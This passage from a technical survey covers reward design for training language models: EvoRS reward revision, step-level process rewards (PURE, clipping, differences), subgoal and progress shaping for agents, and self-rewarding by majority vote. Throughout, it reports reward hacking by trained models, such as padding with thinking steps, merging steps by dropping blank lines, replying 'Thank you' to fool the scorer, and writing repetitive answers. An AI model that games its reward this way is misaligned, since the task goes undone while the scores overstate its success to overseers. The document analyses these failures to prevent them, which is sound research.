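In *EvoRS* (September 2026), Li, Chen and colleagues automated the revision of the reward. They trained language models to write and to play characters in a story. A fixed language model, Qwen3.5-27B, scores each answer against a list of criteria. EvoRS can change the criteria, how the model turns them into scores, and how several scores are combined into one.

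The scoring method matters because an ordinary quality score misses some faults. In one test, answers with invented facts or false claims to authority averaged 0.71 out of 1 for general quality, but 0.42 under a method that starts from full marks and deducts points for each flaw.

Every five training steps, another language model, GPT-5.4, examines the policy's recent answers and their scores. If it finds a fault in the reward, it proposes several revisions. The program then rescores those answers under the current reward and each proposed one. A revision must run without errors, avoid a large drop in any of several measures of reliability, and keep enough spread between scores for the policy to learn from. The program adopts the revision that best corrects the fault while leaving good answers' scores intact, or keeps the current reward if none is better. At step 25 of one writing run, for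 instance, it adopted stricter criteria against unfilled placeholders, unsupported details and visible word counts.

Three other language models judged the finished policies. In role-play, the average score rose from 60.9 before training to 65.7 with EvoRS, while four rival methods scored between 58.6 and 60.0. In writing, the average rose from 54.9 to 57.0, but the best rival reached 56.5. EvoRS beat that rival on 502 prompts and lost on 463. A separate audit found known forms of reward hacking in 6.5 per cent of the writing answers after EvoRS training, compared with 7.7 per cent before training and 10 to 15 per cent for the rivals.

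Both good criteria and the timing of reward revisions seem to matter. Using the final version of the role-play reward from the first step onward gave a score of only 60.6, and removing the option to reject every proposed revision gave 63.9. The procedure is slower than training with fixed criteria, averaging about 800 seconds per writing step instead of 510.

The described procedure for accepting a revision does not include a human verdict. The program's checks do not depend on the policy's estimates, but most of them test properties of the scores, such as spread, rather than whether the scores are right. The spread requirement would reject Samuel's example of a formula that gives every position a score of 64, but not a formula that consistently favours long answers.

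The nearest thing to an outside signal is GPT-5.4's diagnosis. The policy's training cannot change GPT-5.4, so EvoRS is not a closed loop like channel Zu. But GPT-5.4 is itself a learned judge, and if it shares a blind spot with the scoring model, the procedure may never correct it. (Its instructions also include a field for an accuracy score, which could bring in outside information if it came from human labels.)

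People identified the forms of reward hacking for the audit by reading answers from the untrained policy, and the researchers hid these categories from GPT-5.4. People also labelled 60 randomly chosen answers, and their majority verdict agreed with both automatic auditors in 85 per cent of cases. The audit is therefore better evidence that EvoRS reduced reward hacking than EvoRS's own scores would be, but it did not influence which revisions the program accepted.

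## Rewarding the steps of a language model's work, 2022 to 2026

A reward model that scores only whole answers gives a language model little help with a long solution, because a low score doesn't show which step was wrong. This is Minsky's credit-assignment problem, and researchers have tried his remedy of rewarding parts of the work as well as the result. A process reward model scores each step of a solution. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026), training usually aims to maximize the sum of these scores. This rewards the model for writing more high-scoring steps, whether or not they solve the problem.

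### Where step scores come from

People can label the steps of a solution by reading it line by line. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) credits Hunter Lightman and colleagues with doing this on a large scale in 2023. Their dataset, PRM800K, is a public collection of mathematics solutions with a human verdict on each step.

Other researchers label steps automatically. A program takes a solution up to a given step, has a language model finish it several times, and counts how many of the completions reach the correct answer. If six out of eight do, the step scores 0.75. If only one in eight does after the next step, that next step probably contains a mistake. This method requires a known answer but no human to label the steps. It takes a lot of computing, since a ten-step solution with eight completions per step requires 80 completions.

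Automatic labels also measure something slightly different from correctness. A wrong step can score well if the model usually corrects the mistake, and a correct step can score badly if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model. Yang and colleagues cite a comparison in which automatic labels were often worse than human ones but improved when the researchers filtered them against a second judgment.

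An automatic score is a value in the sense used for the maze, because it estimates the success still to come. If a program gives this value as a reward at every step and adds up the rewards, it counts the same expected success many times. The rat that kept stepping in and out of the last corridor gained reward from a similar mistake.

### Choosing among finished answers

A process reward model can be useful even if the model that writes the answers isn't trained further. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained one on PRM800K and used it to choose among 1,024 answers that another model had written to each question. On MATH, a set of competition problems, a single answer was right 42.4 per cent of the time, the most common answer 57.4 per cent, and the answer with the best step scores 62.6 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, the figures were 83.9, 89.7 and 91.6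 per cent.

Choosing among answers by score is less risky than training on the scores, because it can exploit a scoring error only when one of the answers already triggers it. Suppose the scorer gives high marks to the reply "Thank you", which the model writes once in a billion attempts. A program that picks the best of 1,024 answers will choose that reply about once in a million questions. Training on the same scores makes the reply more likely each time the model writes it, until it may become the model's usual answer.

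When researchers choose among answers, they often rank each one by its lowest step score, since one wrong step can spoil a solution. In training, they have usually added the step scores up instead. Cheng and colleagues blamed this difference for much of the reward hacking and proposed PURE, a method that uses the lowest score in training too.

### Nine step scores

In one example from their training runs, the model answered a problem about rotating a complex number. It wrote three preparatory steps, which the researchers call thinking, and six solution steps, and its answer was wrong. The table gives each step's score and its credit under each rule, before any comparison with other answers. Under the sum rule, a step's credit is its own score plus all later scores. Under the lowest-score rule, every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one receives that lowest score, and later steps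 receive 0.

| Step | Score | Credit: sum | Credit: lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

The scorer correctly gave negative scores to the wrong steps here. But the sum rule rewards all three thinking steps and penalises every step of the solution, including step 4, which scored 0.90. A model trained with the sum rule learns to think and then stop. The lowest-score rule makes every step up to the seventh less likely, much as a plain penalty for a wrong answer would.

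In practice, Cheng and colleagues used a softened version of the rule. They multiplied each score r by the weight

exp(−r/T) / Σ exp(−r/T)

where the sum runs over all the steps, and then added up the results as usual. A small T puts nearly all the weight on the worst step. With T at 0.1, the setting they used in training, steps 1 to 5 each receive a credit of about −0.66, steps 6 and 7 about −0.58, and the last two almost nothing. The advantage of this version is that the rest of the training program can stay as it is.

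The lowest-score rule removes the reward for padding. Ten thinking steps that score 0.9 each add up to 9, but their lowest score is still 0.9. However, the rule still favours avoiding difficult steps over attempting the solution. If the model in the example had stopped after its three thinking steps, its lowest score would have been 0.75 instead of −0.70. A complete and correct solution whose weakest step scored 0.75 would have earned no more than that.

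### What happened in training

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, on about 8,000 problems from MATH. Some runs used only step scores. Others used only a verifiable reward, which was 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 if it didn't. A third group used step scores on every problem, plus the verifiable reward on a random tenth of them.

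With the sum rule, training collapsed at step 25, even when a tenth of the problems had known answers. The average score over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 per cent before training to about 30 per cent by step 80. With the lowest-score rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. On one of the benchmarks, the runs with step scores reached the same accuracy as the run with verifiable rewards in about 30 per cent as many training steps.

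Combining lowest-score credit with a tenth of the verifiable rewards produced the best model. Starting from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it averaged 53.3 per cent over the five benchmarks and reached 82.5 per cent on AMC23, a set of American competition problems. The model trained only on verifiable rewards averaged 48.3 per cent. The paper reports an average of 49.3 per cent for the model trained only on step scores, but that model's five individual scores average 48.3, so step scores alone seem to have done no better than verifiable rewards alone.

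AMC23 accounts for most of the combined method's lead. The combined model scored 82.5 per cent on it, and the other two scored 60. On the other four benchmarks, the three models' averages are within a point of one another. The combination also came first on the two other starting models, scoring 47.6 per cent against 43.8 for verifiable rewards alone on one, and 43.3 against 40.6 on the other. These scores come from the best version saved during each run, which makes a method that later breaks down look better than it is.

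The method that used only step scores broke down in every run. In one run, at training step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Adding a small share of verdicts based on known answers prevented this failure. The known answers serve as Minsky's Trainer, since nothing the model writes can change them.

### The hacks that remained

The researchers describe three ways in which models exploited the step scores. The first was thinking without solving, as in the table. In one case, a model given a sum of trigonometric terms listed seven steps, from choosing identities to "combine results", without calculating anything.

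Another hack came from the way the program compared answers. Training methods of this kind score an answer relative to others for the same question by subtracting a baseline. If the program subtracts the baseline once for every step, answers with more steps lose more. For example, if two answers each have a total score of 0.6 and the baseline is 0.1 per step, a one-step answer ends up with 0.5 and a ten-step answer with −0.4. The program used blank lines to identify new steps, so the model stopped leaving blank lines and wrote the whole solution as a single step. Cheng and colleagues fixed this by changing the baseline.

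The third hack ended the runs that had no verifiable rewards. Instead of attempting the problem, the model wrote "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The scorer judges each step using only that step and the ones before it, so a harmless opening line can score well even if no solution follows. Lowest-score credit doesn't help, because a reply consisting of one harmless step has no low score. Cheng and colleagues considered this hack inevitable with a scorer of this design.

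Verifiable rewards relied on an outside signal, the known answers, but did not measure the quality of the writing. In a run that combined them with doubled step scores, the model began at training step 361 to produce very long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly. The answer checker gave them full marks, and training collapsed four steps later. Giving such answers a reward of 0 didn't help much, because the model switched to repeating itself in different words, which the repetition detector missed.

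### Clipping and differences

In 2024, Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues (a different group from the one that measured over-optimisation) had already reported that step scores could make training worse than rewarding correct answers alone. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, models earned high scores by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. The group proposed two remedies, clipping the step scores and using the differences between consecutive scores. Both cap the total reward a solution can collect.

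Clipping caps each score at a threshold and then subtracts the threshold, so no step can earn more than 0. With a threshold of 0.7, the three thinking steps in the table would each earn 0, and step 5 would earn −0.53 − 0.7 = −1.23. The model therefore can't increase its total reward by adding good steps, though it still loses reward for bad ones. On its own, this rule would favour writing as little as possible, so it must be combined with a separate reward for the correct answer.

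The difference method subtracts the next step's score from the present one. If the scores are r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, and the last step keeps its own score, the total is

(r₁ − r₂) + (r₂ − r₃) + (r₃ − r₄) + r₄ = r₁

Every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these scores cancel and only the first remains. The same cancellation happens when the sum starts at a later step, so each step's credit is its own score, and a model can't increase it by writing more steps. For the three thinking steps in the table, the differences are 0.22, −0.24 and 0.99, which add up to 0.97, whereas the scores themselves add up to 2.71.

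The scores cancel much as they do in potential-based shaping, except that the next score is subtracted from the current one. The total depends only on the first score, so a high first score can still reward a poor solution, and the reward for the final answer again has to correct this.

### Should long tasks have denser rewards?

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried process reward models while developing its reasoning model R1 and listed them among its unsuccessful attempts in its 2025 report. The first of its three reasons was that in general reasoning, it is hard to define where one step ends and another begins. It is also hard to decide whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may not be good enough and human labels are too slow to collect at scale. Finally, a learned scorer leads to reward hacking, and retraining it takes more computing and complicates training. DeepSeek accepted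 that process reward models could rank finished answers well, but did not think their benefit in training justified the extra computing. R1 instead learned to reason largely from rewards computed by simple rules.

The experiments with PURE support much of this. The model that avoided blank lines exploited an arbitrary definition of a step, and the runs that relied on step scores alone all ended in reward hacking. Yang and colleagues add that each extra reward gives a model something new to exploit, so a single reward at the end leaves it less to exploit. They also argue that rewarding only the result leaves the learner free to find methods nobody would have thought to reward, and cite the move with which the program AlphaGo surprised expert Go players in 2016.

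But a reward only for the result has faults too. Yang and colleagues point out that a model can reach the right answer for the wrong reasons and still earn full reward. On long tasks, it may never earn any. Many current methods compare several attempts at the same task and learn from the differences in reward. If every attempt fails, there are no differences, and the model learns nothing from the task. With a success rate of p and G independent attempts, the chance of this is

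(1 − p)^G

*TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that the chance of all eight attempts failing is 66 per cent when the model succeeds one time in twenty, and 92 per cent when it succeeds one time in a hundred.

The same formula helps to explain why both sides have evidence. A model that already solves 40 per cent of its problems, about the average of the stronger model in the PURE experiments before training, fails all eight attempts less than 2 per cent of the time. Step scores may speed up its learning, but it can learn without them. An agent that works for hours on a task it almost never completes needs some earlier sign of progress, like the rat in the strict maze. How far that sign can be trusted depends on its source. DeepSeek's last two objections apply to a learned judge of reasoning, but much less strongly where a program can directly check an intermediate result,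 such as a file or a database.

### Subgoals on websites

Language-model agents carry out tasks that take many actions, such as finding an order on a shopping site or copying a software project. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Gooding and colleagues (2026) examined how such agents fail on WebArena-Lite, a set of tasks on imitation websites. Three of the agents got stuck partway in 42 to 49 per cent of their failures, often while repeating the same few actions.

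Their training method, MiRA, teaches a model to estimate progress. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, divides each task into subgoals and checks when the agent completes them. The program then fills in the progress between subgoals in a straight line. Suppose a successful run of nine steps has three subgoals, and the agent completes the first two at steps 2 and 4. Progress is one third at step 2, a half at step 3 and two thirds at step 4. The program counts the last subgoal as complete only when the run ends, so progress is about 0.87 at step 7 and 1 at step 9. A second network learns to predict these numbers, and its prediction P serves as a potential. At each step, the agent earns its ordinary reward plus

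α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where α sets the size of the extra reward.

As with potential-based shaping, an agent that goes round in a loop gains almost no extra reward. (With discounting, it gains a little, because the gain comes before the loss and the formula leaves out γ.) Over a whole undiscounted run, the extra reward is at most α, however many steps the agent takes. But an agent that stops two thirds of the way keeps two thirds of that reward, whereas under strict potential-based shaping it would lose it at the end. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they don't follow the strict form. As other safeguards, they derive the progress signal from runs that reached the final goal and use a separate network to estimate only the chance of final success.

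The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the extra reward still enters the calculation that updates the policy. The subgoals are also an imperfect measure of success, since about one in five runs that completed all of them still failed the task, and about 40 per cent of successful runs skipped at least one subgoal. During training, a learned judge also decided whether the agent had completed the task, so there was no fully independent signal to correct the agent.

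Even so, a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion parameters succeeded on 43.0 per cent of the benchmark's tasks after training with MiRA, compared with 30.9 per cent after imitating demonstrations alone. WebRL, an earlier reinforcement learning method, reached 35.1 per cent with the same model and starting point.

### A proof that depends on the subgoal

A language model can also supply the potential directly. In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) have a language model divide a task into subgoals and score, from 0 to 1, how close the agent is to the current one. The score serves as the potential Φ(s, g), where s is the situation and g the subgoal. Drawing on the 1999 theorem, they argue that the best policies stay the same however wrong the scores are, and that bad scores can only slow learning.

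If that is right, an agent cannot profit from collecting progress without finishing, because whatever it gains it must later give back. But the shaping reward in the paper is

γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g)

with the same subgoal g in both terms. While the subgoal stays the same, successive rewards cancel. When it changes, they need not. Suppose the first subgoal is to pick up a key and the second is to open a door, and γ is 0.99. Picking up the key raises the score for the first subgoal from 0 to 1, so the agent earns 0.99. The agent then moves on to the door, for which its score is 0. The next reward subtracts this 0 instead of the 1 the agent has just been paid for, and the agent keeps the 0.99. If the planner later issued the key subgoal again, an agent that had meanwhile dropped the key could earn the reward a second time.

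The theorem does apply if the first term uses the new subgoal, as in γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g). But the agent would then lose the reward it had earned for progress on the key when the subgoal changed, so a useful potential would also need to count the subgoals already completed. Ng and colleagues' potential for the four flags counted them.

Hounwanou and colleagues tested their result on a problem with three places, using four sets of potentials, including very large misleading ones. The best policy stayed the same each time. The potentials depended only on the place, so the test could not show what happens when the subgoal changes.

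Their one training experiment did not test the shaping, because scoring every step with a language model would have taken weeks on their computers. The agent received only the subgoals. In a small grid world with a key and a locked door, it succeeded in 9.3 per cent of runs, compared with 28.1 per cent for an ordinary learner without subgoals. With three training runs each, the difference could easily be chance. The agent never advanced past its first subgoal, because the planner wrote instructions such as "Move down to reach the wall" and the program that checked for completion recognised only phrases like "pick up" and "unlock the door".

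### Tev: letting partial progress count

Hu and colleagues deliberately gave up the guarantee. Their training tasks, called Tev-Gym, include rebuilding a clean database from six months of messy shop records. A program first creates the correct records, then damages a copy and gives the agent the damaged files. Because the program has the correct result for every stage, it can measure progress without a learned judge.

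The measure, Φ, is a weighted sum of milestone scores, with each score capped at the lowest score among all the milestones it depends on. Suppose there are three equally weighted milestones, each dependent on the one before, and an agent has cleaned half the data but has produced the later tables and the final report in full. A plain average would give it 0.83, but the cap reduces all three scores to 0.5, and therefore the total as well, so the agent earns nothing extra for writing the report early.

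At each turn, the agent earns the change in Φ, multiplied by 0.25. Since Φ starts at 0, the changes add up to its final value, and the total reward for a run is

R = (1 if the agent submits correct work, otherwise 0) + 0.25 × final Φ

A successful run earns 1.25, and no other run can earn more than 0.25. An agent gains nothing by destroying and repairing its own work, because the loss cancels the gain. The researchers also hid the grading code from the agent and accepted a task only after 14 attempts at cheating on it had all scored 0.

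In one group of eight attempts at the database task, two agents submitted incomplete work, five ran out of space for text, and one built the whole database but never submitted it. A pass-or-fail reward gives all eight the same total of 0, which is the problem Hu and colleagues wanted to solve. With partial credit, the unsubmitted database earns 0.25 and the others earn less, so the model can learn from the differences. Under strict potential-based shaping, the extra rewards would add up to 0, and all eight runs would again have the same total.

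Giving up the guarantee matters when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that always makes 90 per cent progress and never finishes earns a reward of 0.225 per run. Another approach might succeed 15 per cent of the time and otherwise make no progress, which earns 0.15 × 1.25, or about 0.19, on average. The new reward therefore favours the first approach, even though the original task favours the second. The second approach would have to succeed 18 per cent of the time to match the first. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that such reversals are possible, though no unfinished run can score higher than a finished one.

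Tev-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, was tested on 18 computing and mathematics tasks from the benchmark Agents' Last Exam. Given five attempts at each, it fully solved five tasks (28 per cent), up from three (17 per cent) before training. GPT-6 Astra also solved 28 per cent, but it did so in nearly every attempt, while only 16 per cent of Tev-27B's individual attempts succeeded. On a selection of harder tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0, training raised Tev-27B's success rate per attempt from 4 to 10 per cent, compared with 52 per cent for Claude Opus 5.

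The researchers isolated the effect of the reward by training a smaller model on the same kind of tasks with different rewards. A pass-or-fail reward left its average score at 0.25 out of 1, while progress rewards raised it to 0.29. Rewarding the agent on every turn for its current level of progress, rather than for changes in that level, also produced a score of 0.29. However, this version solved one task in five attempts instead of two, and more of its runs ran out of space before submitting anything. An agent rewarded this way can gain more reward by lingering.

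## Language models that reward their own agreement, 2024 to 2026

Known answers for a tenth of the problems were enough to prevent the worst failure of step scores. But many useful problems have no known answer, and people can't check new answers fast enough to supply a large training run, so researchers have tried rewarding a model for agreeing with itself. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer earns a reward if it matches the most common one. The only evidence that an answer is correct is that the model gave it most often, whereas a self-rewarding model that acts as a judge at least reads the answer it scores.

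### Votes and confidence

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) divides these rewards into two families. The first is based on counting votes. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), a method from 2025, a model might answer a question eight times, with five answers of 12, two of 15 and one of 9. Each answer of 12 then earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

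The second family rewards confidence. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The reward may be the probability of the whole answer, the average log probability of its tokens, or a measure of how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a few tokens.

Both families strengthen what the model already prefers. With the penalty β described earlier for leaving the current model, a reward of r makes an answer up to exp(r/β) times as likely relative to an unrewarded one. Suppose β and the reward are both 1, and the most common answer has a probability of 0.4. Each round multiplies its odds by about 2.7, raising its probability to 0.64, 0.83, 0.93 and then 0.97. Real training takes smaller steps, but He and colleagues prove that the probability still approaches 1 if the same answer keeps winning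 the vote and the updates keep raising its probability.

Rewarding confidence has a similar effect. If the reward is the logarithm of an answer's probability and β is again 1, each round squares the probabilities and then rescales them to sum to 1. Two answers that start at 0.6 and 0.4 move to 0.69 and 0.31 after one round, 0.84 and 0.16 after two, and 0.96 and 0.04 after three.

Neither calculation uses the correct answer, so training makes the model more reliable when its most common answer is right and removes the right answer when its most common answer is wrong. Sharpening every problem separately would therefore bring the accuracy of a single attempt to that of the initial majority vote. The gain can be large (15 percentage points in the earlier experiment with MATH problems), but accuracy would not rise any further.

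### Accuracy rises, then falls

He et al. trained the language model Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and tested it on three sets of competition problems. At first, rewarding answers that matched the majority vote worked as well as training on known answers, or slightly better. Later, the share of answers matching the majority kept rising while accuracy fell. They tuned the main settings for five different rewards, and nearly every version eventually failed. The most stable settings lasted about 1,000 training steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

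The rewards failed in different ways. Performance declined slowly under voting and one of the confidence rewards. Rewarding the probability of the whole answer made answers too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. At 0.9 per token, an answer of ten tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of a hundred tokens has 0.00003. Rewards that average confidence over the tokens led the model to pad its answers with repeated text, which is easy to predict.

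The researchers trained the model on 25 problems, one at a time. Its preferred answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred.

The researchers chose six problems on which the most rewarded answer was mostly wrong, and training on each of them still led the model to solve two other problems. This is weaker evidence of general improvement than it may seem, because the model's confidence already favored the correct answers to those two problems, and it had also gone from wrong to right on both when it trained on them directly.

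He and colleagues varied the number of training problems from 32 to 16,384 and gave each run 600 steps of 32 problems. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but every set of 512 or more led to reward hacking. Repeating problems too often cannot be the cause, since the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about once in the largest.

The proposed explanation is that a model can memorise its answers to a few problems without changing much else. After 600 steps, the model trained on 32 problems had a KL divergence of only 0.057 from its starting point, half that of the model trained on 512. Training directly on a test set of 40 problems was also stable and improved accuracy. Training remained stable even on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was nearly always wrong, and the model still did better on two other sets of problems.

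He and colleagues suggest that how long a model can train on its own reward before failing can predict which models will benefit from training on known answers. They recorded the step at which the model's own reward matched the correct reward less than 1 per cent of the time. Among seven models, those that lasted longer also gained more from training on known answers, and the test used less than a fifth of the computing that such training needs. Finding that step requires knowing the correct reward, although they describe the test as needing no known answers.

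The researchers also tested a reward that doesn't depend on agreement, using the number game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Solutions are hard to find but can be checked with arithmetic. The model wrote a solution and then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct. Its verdicts became less accurate around training step 200, when it began to exploit its own judging, but they recovered, and the share of correct solutions kept rising. Training the model with a reward for confidence instead worked much worse.

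This result is preliminary. It comes from one game, Countdown, and the base model with 1.7 billion parameters succeeded with only one of two judging prompts. A version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both, improving from just over 60 per cent to over 80. As in other self-rewarding models, training can also change the judge's verdicts. A calculator would check Countdown answers fully independently of the model, just as a compiler can check some properties of a program.

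### Three votes on one problem

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) proposes that accuracy falls so far, and larger sets of problems are more dangerous, because of what the problems share. Sharpening each problem separately does not explain either effect. Ding's model starts with a single problem that has two possible answers, plus and minus.

Let p be the probability that the model answers plus. Training adjusts the log-odds z = log[p/(1 − p)], which is 0 when p is 0.5 and rises with p. Under the standard learning rule, rewarding a plus answer raises z in proportion to 1 − p, and rewarding a minus answer lowers z in proportion to p.

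The model answers three times and rewards the majority. A plus wins unless both of the other answers are minus, so its chance of a reward is 1 − (1 − p)². A minus wins unless both of the others are plus, so its chance is 1 − p². The average change in z is therefore proportional to

p(1 − p)[1 − (1 − p)²] − p(1 − p)[1 − p²] = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

Ding calls this the drift, F. It is 0 when p is 0.5, positive when plus is more likely and negative when minus is. At p = 0.62 the drift is 0.058. It reaches its maximum of 0.096 at p = 0.79 and then declines, because a model that almost always gives the same answer has little left to learn. On a single problem, the model moves towards whichever answer it already gives more often and stays there.

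### A parameter that every problem trains

Now suppose there are N problems, and the log-odds of each one are

z = u + λv

Each problem has its own u, but v is common to all of them, and λ sets how strongly it affects each one. In a language model, v might be a preference for short answers or for a particular number. The model trains each u only when that problem comes up, so u receives 1/N of the training. Every problem trains v. On average, each update changes a problem's log-odds in proportion to

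F/N + λ² × (average F over all problems)

The factor λ appears twice because it determines both how much a problem changes v and how much v changes the problem. Adding problems slows the first term but not the second.

If plus is the more likely answer to half the problems and minus to the other half, the average drift is zero and v doesn't move. If chance then shifts the log-odds of every problem by 0.1 towards plus, the effect depends on how confident the answers are. When the more likely answer comes up 62 per cent of the time, the log-odds start at 0.5 or −0.5. The shift changes the drift to 0.067 for the plus problems and −0.047 for the minus problems. The average is 0.01 towards plus, so the shift grows. For more confident problems, with log-odds of 2 and −2, the same shift produces an average drift of −0.004, so it shrinks.

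The shift therefore grows only while the favourites have probabilities below 0.79, where the drift peaks. Each problem is meanwhile becoming more confident through its own u, and once the problems pass that point, the danger is over. With more problems, they take longer to reach it. Combining the two rates shows that the shift grows in total by a factor of

[0.096/F(start)]^(λ²N)

With λ at 0.1 and a starting drift of 0.058, this is about 1.7 for 100 problems, 13 for 500 and 170 for 1,000. If the shift becomes large enough to overturn the minority's preferences, every problem ends with the same answer. Taking logarithms gives the critical number of problems:

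N = Λ / (λ² log[0.096/F(start)])

Λ depends on the size of the random fluctuations that start the shift, and Ding fitted a value of about 2.6 from simulations. With λ at 0.1 and initial log-odds of 0.5, the critical number is about 500, compared with 536 in simulations.

These numbers apply only to the toy model. They are close to the 512 problems at which He and colleagues saw reward hacking, but the similarity means little because λ can be set freely. Raising λ from 0.035 to 0.28 lowered the simulated threshold from 5,750 problems to 60. Ding did not measure λ in a language model.

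The simulations confirmed the theory's other main predictions. In runs that collapsed, the self-given reward rose to 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80 to 50 per cent, which is what a model scores by giving every problem the same answer. Increasing the batch size sixteenfold only about doubled the critical number. When all the problems started beyond the 0.79 point, the model did not change any of its answers, even in sets of 16,384 problems.

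Sharing can also protect the model. If becoming more confident about one problem makes the model more confident in its existing answers to the others, all the problems leave the dangerous range sooner. When Ding made this kind of sharing strong enough, no simulated set collapsed, whatever its size. Sharing can therefore help or harm, as can the shared weights that let false values grow in value learning.

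### Testing the idea in a small Transformer

Ding tested the theory on a small Transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The network received six digits and had to decide whether the first three added up to more than the last three. It trained briefly on correct answers and then only on its own majority votes.

In one version, the network processed each input twice, the second time with the two halves swapped, and subtracted the second result from the first, which cancelled any bias shared by all answers. This version collapsed in none of 168 runs. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, it collapsed in 335 of 336. That is good evidence that a shared bias causes this kind of collapse, but the method relies on the fact that swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer in this task, and most questions have no such symmetry.

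In one set of conditions, an ordinary version collapsed in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more. Making its answers more random at the start also led to more collapses.

Predicting collapse from the untrained network was less successful. Ding's best method correctly predicted the majority outcome in 71 per cent of test conditions, while always predicting collapse would have been right in 73 per cent. The method ranked the runs well by risk but underestimated the risk. One network predicted to be almost immune collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. This is partly because training changes how strongly problems affect one another, while the theory treats those effects as fixed.

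Ding also tried to prevent collapse with an entropy bonus, a reward for using plus and minus equally often across a batch. In the toy model, a bonus with a weight of at least 0.5 stopped the collapse without slowing the sharpening of answers to individual problems. In the Transformer, 7 of 8 runs collapsed without the bonus, and none of 24 did with a weight of at least 0.5. But accuracy still fell to chance. The network gave balanced, confident answers that followed a pattern unrelated to the sums.

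The bonus had blocked only one collective failure. A network has other shared directions, which push the answers to some problems towards plus and others towards minus, and the strongest of these came to determine the answers. Samuel's fixed piece count had a similar weakness, because his program could pass the check with a useless formula. Balance among the answers isn't evidence that any of them is right, and when the correct answers are unbalanced, the bonus rewards mistakes.

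### How much exploration prevents collapse

A designer can also try to keep the model's probability spread over several answers to each problem. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, call any part of training that does this "exploration" and calculate how strong it must be to prevent collapse. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes answers more random, does not count as exploration because in their model it changes the speed of collapse but not the outcome.

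Their simplest case has n possible answers to one problem. The reward for an answer is the chance that another sample agrees with it, which is the answer's own probability pᵢ. A second term pulls the model towards the uniform policy, which gives every answer the probability 1/n. The log-odds score of answer i then changes at the rate

pᵢ(pᵢ − S) + c(1/n − pᵢ)

where S is the average reward, the sum of all the squared probabilities, and c is the strength of the pull.

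Near the uniform policy, if one answer gains a small extra probability ε, the first term adds about ε/n to its rate and the second subtracts cε. The advantage grows if c is below 1/n and fades if c is above it, so the lower boundary is c = 1/n.

The upper boundary comes from policies with one leading answer. If the leader has probability M and the others share the rest equally, the two terms balance when

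c = M(1 − M) × n/(n − 1)

The right-hand side reaches its maximum, n/(4(n − 1)), when M is one half. If the pull is stronger than that, no leading answer can keep its lead.

For ten answers, the boundaries for c are 0.10 and about 0.28. Below 0.10, almost every starting policy ends up dominated by the answer that was most likely at first. Above 0.28, every policy becomes uniform. Between these values, the result depends on the starting policy. With c at 0.2, the two terms balance at M = 0.24 and M = 0.76, so a leading answer that starts above 24 per cent rises to 76 per cent, and one that starts below 24 per cent falls to 10 per cent.

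It is therefore easier to prevent an answer from taking over than to dislodge it later. Stopping an answer that starts at 15 per cent takes a pull of only about 0.14, while dislodging one that has reached 50 per cent takes 0.28. But the pull prevents a dominant answer only by making all ten answers equally likely, so it doesn't help identify the right one.

Hwang and Hwang tested the boundaries on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter language model, which answered 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Because the model compared only 16 samples per question, the predicted boundaries were slightly lower, at 0.0875 and 0.243. When they slowly increased the pull on a collapsed model, its dominant answers stopped dominating at 0.240 to 0.243 in all four runs. When they slowly reduced the pull on a model that had not collapsed, it collapsed at 0.103 to 0.119. The boundaries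 depend on the reward. For a majority vote with the same number of samples, they are 0.363 and 0.766.

The theory treats each question separately, but in the experiment the questions collapsed together. In nine of the ten runs that began without dominant answers and then collapsed at a fixed pull, the model came to favour the same letter for every question. This resembles the collective failure in Ding's model, though the model in the experiment already favoured the same letter for most questions at the start.

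An exploration term that treats all answers alike never changes their order of likelihood, so the answer that starts out most likely stays most likely. The term can keep the right answer among the samples, but correcting a wrong majority requires a signal that distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

### Before or after normalisation

Another way to keep a model from losing rare answers is to add a bonus to their reward. The size of bonus needed depends on where the training program adds it. Many programs use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward of a group of answers from each reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary.

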